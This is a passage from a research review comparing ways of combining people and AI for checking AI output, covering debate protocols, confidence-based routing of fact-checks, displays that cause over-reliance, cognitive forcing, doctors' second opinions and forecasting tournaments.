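The closest later result comes from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which used AI models as judges. One AI proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic then decided whether to agree with it. Adding the critic helped the weaker judge in three of five pairs of models, compared with open consultancy, where the judge hears only from the AI that proposed the solution. In those three pairs, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges did not reject many more of the right ones. A single critique worked as well as a longer exchange.

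In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Human judges could easily make the same mistake. The freelancers' research suggests that giving people something to check does not ensure they check it well.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a protocol that relies less on the judge. Two AIs with different answers looked for the exact point on which they disagreed and changed their answers if they saw reason to. Weaker AI judges were then right 62.1% of the time on expert-level questions, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. But when the two AIs agree, the judge mostly accepts their answer, so accuracy depends mainly on the AIs. This is close to simply trusting them, and the researchers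 assume that the AIs are generally honest.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) keeps the everyday arrangement of one person and one AI, but the person accepts an answer only if it passes a series of checks. A false claim with a 30% chance of passing each of five independent checks has about a 0.2% chance of passing them all. It is hard to know those chances and to carry out the checks correctly. Web searches that all miss the same error would give much less protection than the calculation implies.

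Novices using AI can also do better than experts and still add nothing to the AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to several leading models beat the expert baseline on three of the four biology benchmarks that had one. Yet the models often did better alone than the novices did with them. The main exception was a set of short-answer questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test across many subjects. People may have more to add when an AI's confidence is low, since *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that human raters were more accurate than the model in those cases.

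## Which ways of combining people and AI improve checking?

In most experiments on working with AI, people see the AI's answer and then make the final decision themselves. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found this arrangement in more than 95% of the results they collected. Their meta-analysis covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with AI that predates chatbots. They included only experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

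### What 106 experiments found on average

People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two by 0.23. The second comparison came out very differently for different kinds of experiment:

| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 |
| People better alone | +0.46 |
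| Decisions between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating text or images | +0.19 (could be zero) |
| Expert participants | −0.23 |
| Non-expert participants | −0.23 |

Overseeing an AI involves deciding whether its output is correct, and decisions are the less promising kind of task for combining people and AI. But results vary widely around the average. People working with AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone in 140 of the 315 results that measured accuracy on decision tasks.

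The largest difference is between tasks where people did better alone than the AI and tasks where the AI did better alone. In one set of experiments by Ángel Cabrera and colleagues, the AI was right 73% of the time in each task. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to always accept its answers. At identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

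That may be true, but part of the split comes from the comparison itself. When people working alone outperform the AI, a team only has to improve on the people to beat both. AI help improved people's results more when the AI was the stronger of the two (0.74 standard deviations) than when it was the weaker (0.40), but not enough to match the AI working alone.

The identical figures for experts and non-experts suggest only that experts are no better than other people at using AI advice to outperform both the AI and themselves working alone. They don't show that expertise makes no difference to accuracy, because the analysis compares each group with its own unaided results and with the AI it used, and different groups did different tasks.

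Showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no clear difference either. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend more research on dividing the work between people and AI. Only three of the 106 experiments had tried this with roles fixed in advance. In one of them, Patrick Hemmer and colleagues trained an AI to classify images and also to predict how people would classify them. The AI classified an image itself when its confidence was higher than the confidence it predicted for a person, and passed the rest to people. Together they were right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone.

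Dividing the work doesn't always help. In another of the three experiments, people edited summaries drafted by an AI, and the results were slightly worse than summaries people wrote from scratch. In their 2026 update on generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams that divided the work did better on average, but this finding is tentative because they tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests.

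### Sending the AI's doubtful cases to people

Confidence-based routing keeps the AI's judgment where its confidence is high and sends the other cases to people. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a 2025 study by Rishub Jain, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tested it on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users. The overseer decided whether each sentence was factually accurate. The official answer was the majority vote of three trained fact-checkers.

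The AI overseer was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers trained to check facts. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, threw out badly formatted attempts and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining attempts that gave that verdict. For example, if 24 of 30 remaining attempts had the verdict "accurate", the confidence was 80%.

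The human overseers were 475 online workers with no special skill in fact-checking, who could search the web but had no AI help. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. A majority vote among an average of 5.5 people per sentence was right 80.6% of the time, though the paper's appendix gives 84.7%, still below the AI. If people's mistakes had been independent, the vote would have been right about 90% of the time and beaten the AI, but the same sentences were presumably hard for everyone.

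People were less accurate than the AI overall, but more accurate when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the people's vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI.

The gain from routing follows from these figures. Let *r* be the share of cases that go to people, *H* the people's accuracy on those cases, *A* the AI's accuracy on the same cases, and *K* its accuracy on the cases it keeps. Then:

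- accuracy of the AI alone = (1 − *r*)*K* + *rA*
- accuracy with routing = (1 − *r*)*K* + *rH*
- gain = *r*(*H* − *A*)

Here *r* is 280 / 1,918, or 14.6%, and the people's advantage is 71.3 − 60.5 = 10.8 points. The gain is 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 points, which raises accuracy from 87.7% to the 89.3% that Jain and colleagues report. People got about 200 of the 280 sentences right and the AI got about 169, so routing corrected a net total of about 30 sentences.

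People's overall accuracy doesn't appear in the formula, so overseers who are worse than the AI overall can still improve on it if they are better on the cases they receive. The choice of cases is therefore essential. If the researchers had picked 280 sentences at random, people would have been about 7 points less accurate than the AI on them, and the combined accuracy would have fallen by about one point.

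By the same formula, expert fact-checkers who were 10 points more accurate than these workers on the doubtful sentences would have added another 1.5 points to overall accuracy. Even perfect fact-checkers would have raised it only to about 93.5%, because about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 mistakes were in sentences where its confidence was above the threshold, so no person would have looked at them. To catch those, the researchers would have needed a better way of finding the AI's mistakes or a higher threshold. A higher threshold also sends people more cases on which the AI is more accurate than they are.

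Routing did better than the AI alone at every threshold in a range below 74%, so the result doesn't depend on choosing exactly 62%. But the researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain would probably be a little smaller on new sentences. The method also needs an AI that is less confident when it is likely to be wrong. This one was, but an AI that is confident in its wrong answers wouldn't send people the cases they should see. As AI improves, people may also have an advantage on fewer cases.

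### What to show the people who check

Jain and colleagues next tested whether the AI could help people with the doubtful sentences, even though it was worse at them than people were. They compared ten conditions, with about 72 different people in each. One group had no help. Eight groups saw different parts of the AI's work, such as its search results, the quotations it chose as evidence, its reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw a kind of debate, with one output containing arguments that the sentence was accurate and another containing arguments that it was inaccurate.

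The table gives individual people's accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences in five of the conditions. The 45% follows from the overall figures for the fourth row.

| What people saw | All doubtful sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
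| The same with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

Evidence alone was the only display that helped when the AI was right without doing harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right, but it also led people to accept wrong verdicts on sentences they would have judged correctly on their own. These effects nearly cancelled out, leaving an overall gain of 2.5 points that could be due to chance. Adding the AI's confidence didn't prevent the harm. A verdict with a confidence score but no reasons also caused over-reliance, while a verdict by itself caused no clear harm.

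The instructions warned people several times that the AI could be wrong. In another test, the researchers offered people a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy. People without AI help did better on the sentences the AI got wrong, but people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them.

The debate display is a poor test of debate in general. Nobody had trained the AI to argue for both sides, and neither side could answer the other. People also had to read about twice as much text as in any other condition, and they may have ignored it.

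The harm from reasoning and verdicts is well supported, since chance would produce a drop that large less than one time in a thousand. The benefit of evidence alone is less certain. In a single comparison, chance would produce a gain as large as the one from 67.3% to 73.3% about one time in 43. But the researchers compared each of nine displays against no help, and if none of the displays had an effect, at least one would differ that much from no help about one time in five.

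The best display also depends on which cases people receive. The AI's verdicts were wrong on 39.5% of the doubtful sentences but only 12.3% of all 1,918 sentences. If each display had the same effects everywhere, showing reasoning and verdicts would raise people's accuracy across the full set by about 11 points, and showing evidence alone would raise it by about 7. A company that tested the displays on ordinary cases could therefore choose the one with verdicts, then use it on the cases where it does the most harm.

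Evidence may help because people can check a quotation quickly. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. Checking a paragraph of reasoning can take as much work as answering the original question, so people are tempted to accept it without checking.

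More elaborate displays don't seem to solve the problem. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the display's design changed how often people followed the AI's advice, but not how well they told good advice from bad. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%. If each trial had one right answer, their accuracy was at least 11 percentage points lower than if they had always accepted the advice.

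### How much of the 91.3% came from practice

The highest accuracy in *Human-AI Complementarity* was 91.3%, which Jain and colleagues reached by sending the doubtful sentences to people who saw the AI's evidence. Sending them to people without help was 2 points less accurate. But to get enough votes on each sentence, the researchers had opened the new experiment to everyone who had taken part before, so many of the people who saw the evidence may also have had practice that the comparison group lacked.

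A third wave of experiments, again open to earlier participants, allows a fairer comparison. By then, people without help were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first wave. All the figures below combine a majority vote on the doubtful sentences with the AI's verdicts on the rest.

| People who judged the doubtful sentences | What they saw | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
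| First wave | No help | 89.3% |
| Open to earlier participants | Evidence | 91.3% |
| Third wave | No help | 90.3% |
| Third wave | Evidence | 90.5% |
| Third wave | Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

The third-wave raters closed half of the 2-point gap without any help. In the same wave, raters who saw evidence and raters who had no help differed by only 0.2 points, which chance could easily explain. Seeing everything, including verdicts and confidence, lowered practised people's individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences to 70.0%, compared with 74.1% for people without help.

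The rest of the gap may come more from the number of votes than from the evidence. Individuals in the 91.3% experiment were right on 75.1% of the doubtful sentences, only one percentage point more than unaided people in the third wave. But their majority vote was right on 84.5%, while the routing formula implies about 78% for the third-wave vote. The third wave had only 3.6 ratings per sentence, compared with about five in the earlier experiment, and a majority vote of fewer people is usually less accurate.

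Evidence may still help beginners, since the clearest gain came from the wave in which people had less practice. But the 91.3% figure is not a good reason to think that evidence adds 2 points. Routing has much better support, because it beat the AI's 87.7% in every wave and with every display the researchers tried.

People working without help improved, which also complicates the case for procedure. Practice, or something that came with it, raised the result of routing by about a point, several times what the evidence display added in the third wave. Some of this could be selection, if people who were good at fact-checking were more likely to return. Either way, the same procedure worked better with better overseers. The study doesn't show how much experts would have added, because it used the trained fact-checkers only to supply the official answers.

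### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A protocol can also change when people see the AI's suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, meant to make people think before accepting a suggestion. One group had to answer before seeing the suggestion and could then revise. Another had to click a button to see it, and a third had to wait 30 seconds for it.

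The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and then choose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the photographs and explained its suggested replacements. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient. The figures in the first column are approximate and are inferred from the overall results.

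| Group | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40% | 49% | 42% |
| AI's suggestion shown at once | 72% | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 67% | 27% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled people's accuracy when the AI was wrong, but they still did far worse than people who never saw its suggestion. They also seem to have rejected more of its correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Every group would have done much better by always accepting the AI's choice, which was right for 75% of the photographs.

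This kind of procedure is most useful when missing an AI's mistake is much worse than rejecting a correct answer. A safety inspector might be willing to reject a few good designs to catch a dangerous one. But the experiment doesn't show that answering first is the best way to catch mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues found no clear difference between the three designs, and a 30-second delay is easier to add to most software.

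The benefit also depended partly on the person. When the AI was wrong, participants who enjoy demanding mental work clearly improved at the whole task, including choosing a replacement. Other participants also got better at identifying the ingredient, but did not clearly improve at the whole task. Participants tended to give lower ratings to the designs they did best with when the AI was wrong, so an organisation that chose a procedure by asking its staff might pick a worse one.

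Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgments about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The designs failed especially among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The freelancers whom Recchia and colleagues hired also gave their own probabilities before seeing GPT-4's answers, but did no better than GPT-4 alone.

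### First or second opinion for doctors

Doctors are a harder test of the order of judgment because their own first answers are often good. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases based on real patients. One group could use a customised version of GPT-4 from the start. The other group first worked out an answer with ordinary medical resources, then pasted it into the AI along with the case, and could then revise it. The AI was supposed to produce its own answer, compare it with the doctor's and comment on where the two agreed and differed.

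Other doctors, who didn't know which answers came from which group, marked the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average scores were:

| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Doctors before seeing the AI's opinion | 75% |
| AI gives the second opinion | 82% |
| AI gives the first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

(The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone.) Doctors did better with either order than with ordinary resources, but the difference between the two orders could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts most likely to affect a patient, doctors who got the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first. This was a secondary measure, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it points against making doctors answer first.

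The second opinion helped. After doctors saw it, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. But neither order gave the doctors a clear advantage over the AI alone. The AI-alone score came from only 30 responses, too few to detect a small difference.

The AI's second opinions were also less independent than the researchers intended. They told it to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but that answer was already in the conversation. In a sample of cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% of the time when it had not. Everett and colleagues suspect that the AI was anchoring on the doctor's answer, much as people anchor on an AI's. If so, a doctor who had missed the right diagnosis was less likely to get a useful second opinion.

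A better procedure would give the case to the AI without the doctor's answer and compare the two answers only afterwards. That would make their agreement more informative. Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time and an AI 80%, on questions with two possible answers, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree in 62% of cases, and the answer they agree on will be right about 90% of the time. In the other 38%, the AI will be right only about 63% of the time.

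The disagreements can then show which cases need a second review, as low confidence does in routing. If a second doctor reviews those cases and is right 75% of the time, accuracy rises by 0.38 × 12, or about 4.5 points, to 84.5%. This works even if the AI gives no useful confidence score, but it takes a lot of doctors' time, since one doctor has to judge every case and another has to judge more than a third of them. It also works less well if the doctor and the AI tend to make the same mistakes.

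*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent human and AI judgments improves accuracy. This gives organisations a reason to have people answer before seeing the AI's answer, even if they never revise their own. Once a person has seen the AI's answer, their agreement with it is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

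## What do forecasting tournaments show about procedure and talent?

Forecasting tournaments test procedures on questions that nobody can answer yet. A forecast that a president will resign by January is scored against what happens, so amateurs can outscore experts, which they can't do when experts supply the official answers. In one of the largest tournaments, researchers also randomly assigned people to different procedures and followed them for months.

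Forecasters predict events rather than evaluate an AI's work, so the results apply to AI oversight only by analogy. But both tasks require people to weigh incomplete evidence and decide how confident to be.

### Random assignment in the Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, began a tournament in which five university-based groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events. One of them, the Good Judgment Project, produced the best forecasts in each of the first two years. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how it did so.

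The project began with 2,246 participants. They were not specialists in the questions, but all had at least a bachelor's degree and 64% had some postgraduate training. Over two years they forecast 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 2012. Questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and participants could revise their forecasts until a question closed. They received $150 for the first year, regardless of accuracy.

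Some participants traded in prediction markets. The other 1,593 gave probabilities directly, and the researchers randomly assigned them to a kind of training and a way of working. The training took about 45 minutes. One version taught people to imagine more possible futures and use decision trees. The other taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average estimates from polls, models and experts, and watch for overconfidence. A third of the participants had no training.

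Some forecasters worked alone, some worked alone but could see the distribution of other people's forecasts, and some joined teams of up to 25 that shared information on a website. All the teams learned how to explain their forecasts and criticise each other constructively, so even the "untrained" teams had some instruction.

In the second year, the project kept the probability training and compared solo work with teams of up to 15. It also put the 60 most accurate forecasters from the first year, the "superforecasters" (roughly the top 2%), in five teams of 12. The table shows average Brier scores for second-year questions that stayed open for at least a month. The project summed the squared error over all possible outcomes, so always saying 50% on a yes-or-no question would score 0.50.

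| Second-year group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Individuals, training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Teams, training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, trained teams scored 0.11 better than untrained individuals, and superforecasters scored 0.09 better than trained teams. Someone who gave the same probability to the correct outcome of every yes-or-no question would match the untrained individuals' score of 0.39 by giving 56%, the trained teams' 0.28 by giving 63%, and the superforecasters' 0.19 by giving 69%.

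Procedure and selection brought gains of similar size, but only in some periods. In the last week, procedure added 0.10 and selection 0.09. In the first week, procedure added 0.06 and selection 0.15. An organisation that needs an answer quickly might therefore get more from its best people than from putting everyone else in teams.

Most of the procedure's gain came from teamwork. In the middle two weeks, teams without training scored 0.07 better than untrained individuals, while training alone improved scores by 0.03. But the training took little time, and its effect lasted all year. The comparison may also understate the effect of training, since some people in the second year's "no training" group had received the other kind of training the year before.

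### What made the superforecasters better

The researchers chose superforecasters for their results rather than at random, then gave them a better environment, so their scores reflect both talent and procedure. Forty of the 60 had already received some training, because the researchers took five people from each of the first year's 12 conditions, and eight of those conditions included training.

The tournament had three of the four groups the test needs: ordinary forecasters with and without the procedure, and top forecasters with a version of it. It lacked top forecasters who worked alone without training. Procedure matters more than selection if that missing group would have scored worse than the trained teams' 0.28. If training and teamwork help top forecasters as much as everyone else, the missing group would have scored about 0.19 + 0.11 = 0.30, and procedure would matter slightly more.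 If the procedure helps top forecasters by less than 0.09, selection matters more.

Superforecasters also worked much harder. They made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question and answered 95 questions, while people on regular teams made 1.6 forecasts per question and answered 61. Some of their lead probably came from noticing news and revising their forecasts, which other people could do if a rule required it. Failing to revise was a particular problem with forecasts of 100%. Those made early in a question's forecasting period were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for those made near the end.

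Ability must still account for part of the lead. If the 60 had merely been lucky in the first year, they should have fallen back towards the average in the second, but Mellers and colleagues found no sign of that. Working in elite teams could have improved their forecasts enough to hide a small decline, but luck is unlikely to explain much of so large a lead.

The project chose superforecasters for their record on a wide range of questions, not for domain expertise. Better forecasters also tended to score higher on tests of intelligence and open-mindedness. This makes them more like people with oversight skill than like specialists. A company could look for similar people by scoring its overseers on cases with known answers, though those cases would need to resemble the ones whose answers it doesn't know.

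### Calibration, resolution and noise

The Brier score measures a combination of two skills, calibration and resolution. Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Resolution is the ability to tell events that will happen from events that won't. Someone who gives a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, has perfect calibration and no resolution. Training, teamwork and selection improved both skills, but the superforecasters' lead came largely from resolution.

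Forecasting errors can also come from bias, noise or a lack of information. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, given what anyone could reasonably know. On the simpler Brier score, which counts the error only once, a forecaster who says 70% can expect to score 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If a forecaster always says 90%, that bias adds (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04 to the expected score. A forecaster who alternates between 50% and 90% is right on average, but the noise also adds 0.04. Averaging many people's forecasts reduces independent noise but not shared bias.

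More information lowers the expected score below 0.21. If a forecaster could divide these events into two-thirds with a 95% chance and one-third with a 20% chance, the expected score would fall to 0.085. A forecaster who knows only that the chance is 70% cannot get below 0.21 by being more consistent.

Ville Satopää and colleagues used a statistical model to separate these three sources of error in the tournament data. They reported in 2021 that noise reduction played a consistent part in the gains from training, teamwork and selection. This is some evidence in favor of procedures, because rules can make people more consistent without teaching them anything about the subject. It is harder to give people better information through a rule, unless the rule requires them to consult a source they would otherwise have skipped.

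The training seems to have worked partly in this way. In each of the project's four years, trained individuals were 6% to 12% more accurate than untrained ones. By the fourth year, the training covered general principles of probability and some political science, and trained forecasters recorded which principles they had used. Forecasts that started from comparable past events were more accurate than others, while using the political science principles wasn't linked to accuracy. But people chose which principles to apply, so the comparison doesn't prove that one kind of advice was better.

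Working in teams helped forecasters in this tournament more than discussion helped the judges of AI debates, probably because the forecasters had new information to share. They had weeks to look for evidence, and they posted news articles as well as explaining their reasons. The judges had all read the same debate and could not look anything up. Team members who commented more also tended to be more accurate, though keen forecasters may both comment more and forecast better.

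These are averages of individual scores, but an organisation would normally combine the forecasts into one. Combining independent forecasts already removes much of their noise, so teamwork might improve the combined forecast less than it improves each member's.

A good procedure can also do worse on a particular case. In September 2011 the project asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly the rate at which such events had occurred over four-month periods, and sensibly lowered the figure as time passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than untrained individuals, who scored 1.31. An organisation that judged its overseers' procedure by one such failure could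 easily abandon a good procedure.

### The claim that amateurs beat intelligence analysts by 30%

In November 2013 David Ignatius, a columnist for The Washington Post, reported that the tournament's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts with access to secret information. Many people have repeated this as evidence that talented amateurs beat experts. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review for the consultancy Arb Research, technicalities and Misha_Yagudin (2022) call that a misconception.

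The usual evidence for the claim is an unpublished study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament at IARPA, and colleagues. They compared the Good Judgment Project's forecasts with those of a prediction market for intelligence analysts, on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. The analysts' market had an error score of 0.23, and the project's best method had a score of 0.15, which is 34.7% lower when calculated from the unrounded scores.

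That method was a formula that combined the latest forecasts from a selection of participants, giving more weight to people with better records, more expertise and better results on psychological tests. It then "extremized" the result by moving it closer to 0% or 100%.

Extremizing makes sense because different people know different things. If three people each have separate evidence that points to a 70% chance, their average is 70%, but the combined evidence is stronger than any one person's. A simple way to extremize a probability *p* is to replace it with *p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ). With *a* = 2, a forecast of 70% becomes 84%.

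Suppose events with an average forecast of 70% actually happen 85% of the time. On the project's scale, the average would score 0.30 on these events, and extremizing it to 85% would lower the score to about 0.255. This cuts the error by 15% without any new information. Extremizing would make the forecasts worse if the average were already well calibrated, as it might be when everyone relies on the same newspaper, so the organisers had to use past results to choose how much to adjust.

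Other ways of combining the amateurs' forecasts worked much less well. According to technicalities and Misha_Yagudin, the amateurs' own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and a plain average of the amateurs' forecasts did notably worse.

| How organisers combined the forecasts | Amateurs | Analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Notably worse than the analysts' market | Not compared |
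| Prediction market | About the same as the analysts' market | 0.23 |
| Best weighted and extremized method | 0.15 | Not compared |

The amateurs could therefore look worse than the analysts, equal to them or a third better, depending on how organisers combined their forecasts. This is good evidence that how forecasts are combined matters a great deal. It doesn't show that the amateurs were better forecasters, because nobody applied the best method to the analysts' forecasts. Yagudin argues that doing so would probably have improved the analysts' results considerably and closed much of the gap.

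Goldstein and colleagues also picked the winning formula after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate a lead. This probably makes little difference, because several of the project's other methods came within 2% of it.

The review first described the winners as superforecasters. It was corrected after a reader, Tim Oliver, pointed out that the formula drew on thousands of ordinary forecasters and only a few dozen superforecasters. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of the company Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, later confirmed that there are no data directly comparing superforecasters with the analysts. There is only an indirect comparison, in which a prediction market of superforecasters the following year did about as well as the formula that had beaten the analysts.

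The original figure of 30% remains unexplained. When Ignatius published it, fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed. He might have seen early results or figures from a previous year.

It is also unclear how much expertise the analysts had in the questions they forecast. Christian Ruhl, who had written about forecasting for government, commented under the review that intelligence analysts specialise and that the market let them choose what to forecast. A specialist in the politics of the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the price of the rouble as a break from work. The amateurs were also paid for taking part, which may have made them more diligent. Ruhl sees forecasting platforms mainly as a more reliable way to find real experts than looking for a doctorate.

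### Proven forecasters and subject experts

Better comparisons of forecasters with experts show little difference. In the study that technicalities and Misha_Yagudin consider the best, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. The pair found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. In that study, an unpublished extension of similar work, the forecasters had an advantage of about 3%.

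A later tournament had much the same result. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts to predict risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions settled by mid-2025. Because both groups took part in the same tournament, the result compares people and is little evidence about procedure. It does suggest that a good forecasting record can make up for a lack of specialist knowledge, at least on short-term questions.

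The main experiment in Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* suggests that narrow specialisation adds little to political forecasts, but general knowledge and education may add a lot. People sometimes cite the book as evidence that skilled amateurs equal experts, but Gavin, a reviewer at Arb, found that the experiment's "dilettantes" also had doctorates, only in a different area from the one they were forecasting. Undergraduates did far worse than both the dilettantes and the experts.

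Expertise may count for more in fast-moving technical fields. With only 40% confidence, technicalities and Misha_Yagudin suggested that this is true of machine learning, where a forecaster has to understand how models improve. Recent forecasts of AI progress are consistent with their suggestion. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best forecasters, both human and AI, have repeatedly underestimated the speed of progress. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and in November Alpöge and Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. A single surprise doesn't discredit a 5% forecast, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest that past rates of progress are a poor guide here. Some experts dispute that AI is unusually hard to forecast, and these errors don't show that AI researchers would have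 done better.

### People who forecast with an AI's help

In *AI-augmented predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI assistants improve human forecasts. They gave 991 people six forecasting questions and one of three assistants to consult as they liked. One assistant had instructions to reason like a superforecaster. Another had instructions to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened. The third, given to the control group, was a less advanced model that gave no numerical predictions.

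People with either of the stronger assistants were 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group. The deliberately flawed assistant was surprisingly helpful, perhaps because it still supplied useful facts or because people ignored its more extreme advice. The control group had no AI forecast to copy, so the experiment doesn't show that people with assistants predicted better than the assistants would have alone.

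Whether the superforecasting assistant helped more than the flawed one depends on a single question. Without that question, which had very unusual results, the gain is 41% with the superforecasting assistant and 29% with the flawed one. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that with only six questions, one can change the conclusion. If the assistants simply replaced forecasters' judgment, weaker forecasters should have gained more, but the study found no consistent evidence that they did.

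A smaller study, Ming's *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), looked at how people used AI. Ming recruited students and other adults in Berkeley and put them in teams of three, some with access to one of four AI models. Each person made their own forecasts on questions from Polymarket, a real-money prediction market. After the experiment, Ming sorted the people with AI into three groups by how they had used it. The scores are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so always forecasting 50% scores 25.

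| Forecaster | People | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Adopted the AI's answer with little added reasoning | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used the AI to check a guess of their own | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone, average of four models | | 5.5 |
| Polymarket price | | 3.5 |

The people who reasoned with the AI did better than any of the four models alone, the best two of which scored 4.6 (lower is better). But few people worked this way. The 42 people with AI could use it as they pleased, and their average score was about 13.6, hardly better than the 14.7 of people without it and far worse than the AI alone.

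Ming argues that success with AI depends on traits other than reasoning ability. Among people with AI, those who were better at seeing other points of view had lower errors, with a correlation of −0.32. The correlations with error were −0.26 for curiosity and −0.25 for intellectual humility (recognising that one could be wrong), but chance could explain either. Two measures of reasoning ability had correlations of only −0.10 and −0.08. Among people without AI, all these traits were associated with lower errors, and intellectual humility had the strongest correlation, at −0.66.

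The sample is too small to rule out a role for reasoning ability. With 42 people, a correlation of −0.10 is compatible with true values from about −0.39 to 0.21. The nine best users also scored clearly higher than the other AI users on both reasoning tests, and on humility and curiosity. It would be premature for a company to stop testing its overseers' reasoning and test their humility instead.

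The findings about styles are even less certain. Ming did not assign the styles, so the nine successful people may have done well because of who they were rather than how they worked. They could also have come from as few as three teams, whose members discussed the same ten questions. The poor result for people who checked their own guesses is especially odd, since they would have done better by answering 50% every time. In the randomised experiment by Everett and colleagues, doctors who formed a view before getting the AI's opinion improved after seeing it. Nine people who happened to work in a similar order are weak evidence that forming a view first does harm.

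Ming also tested something closer to a procedure, giving a separate group of 30 people a model that responded with questions instead of answers. Nine of them (30%) reasoned with it productively, compared with 21% in the main experiment, but the difference could easily be due to chance. People who would otherwise have copied the AI's answer did no better than people without AI. Users rated the model between 1 and 2 out of 10. Ming plans a larger study that will assign styles where possible, which would show whether people can learn the successful style.

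### AI systems compared with superforecasters

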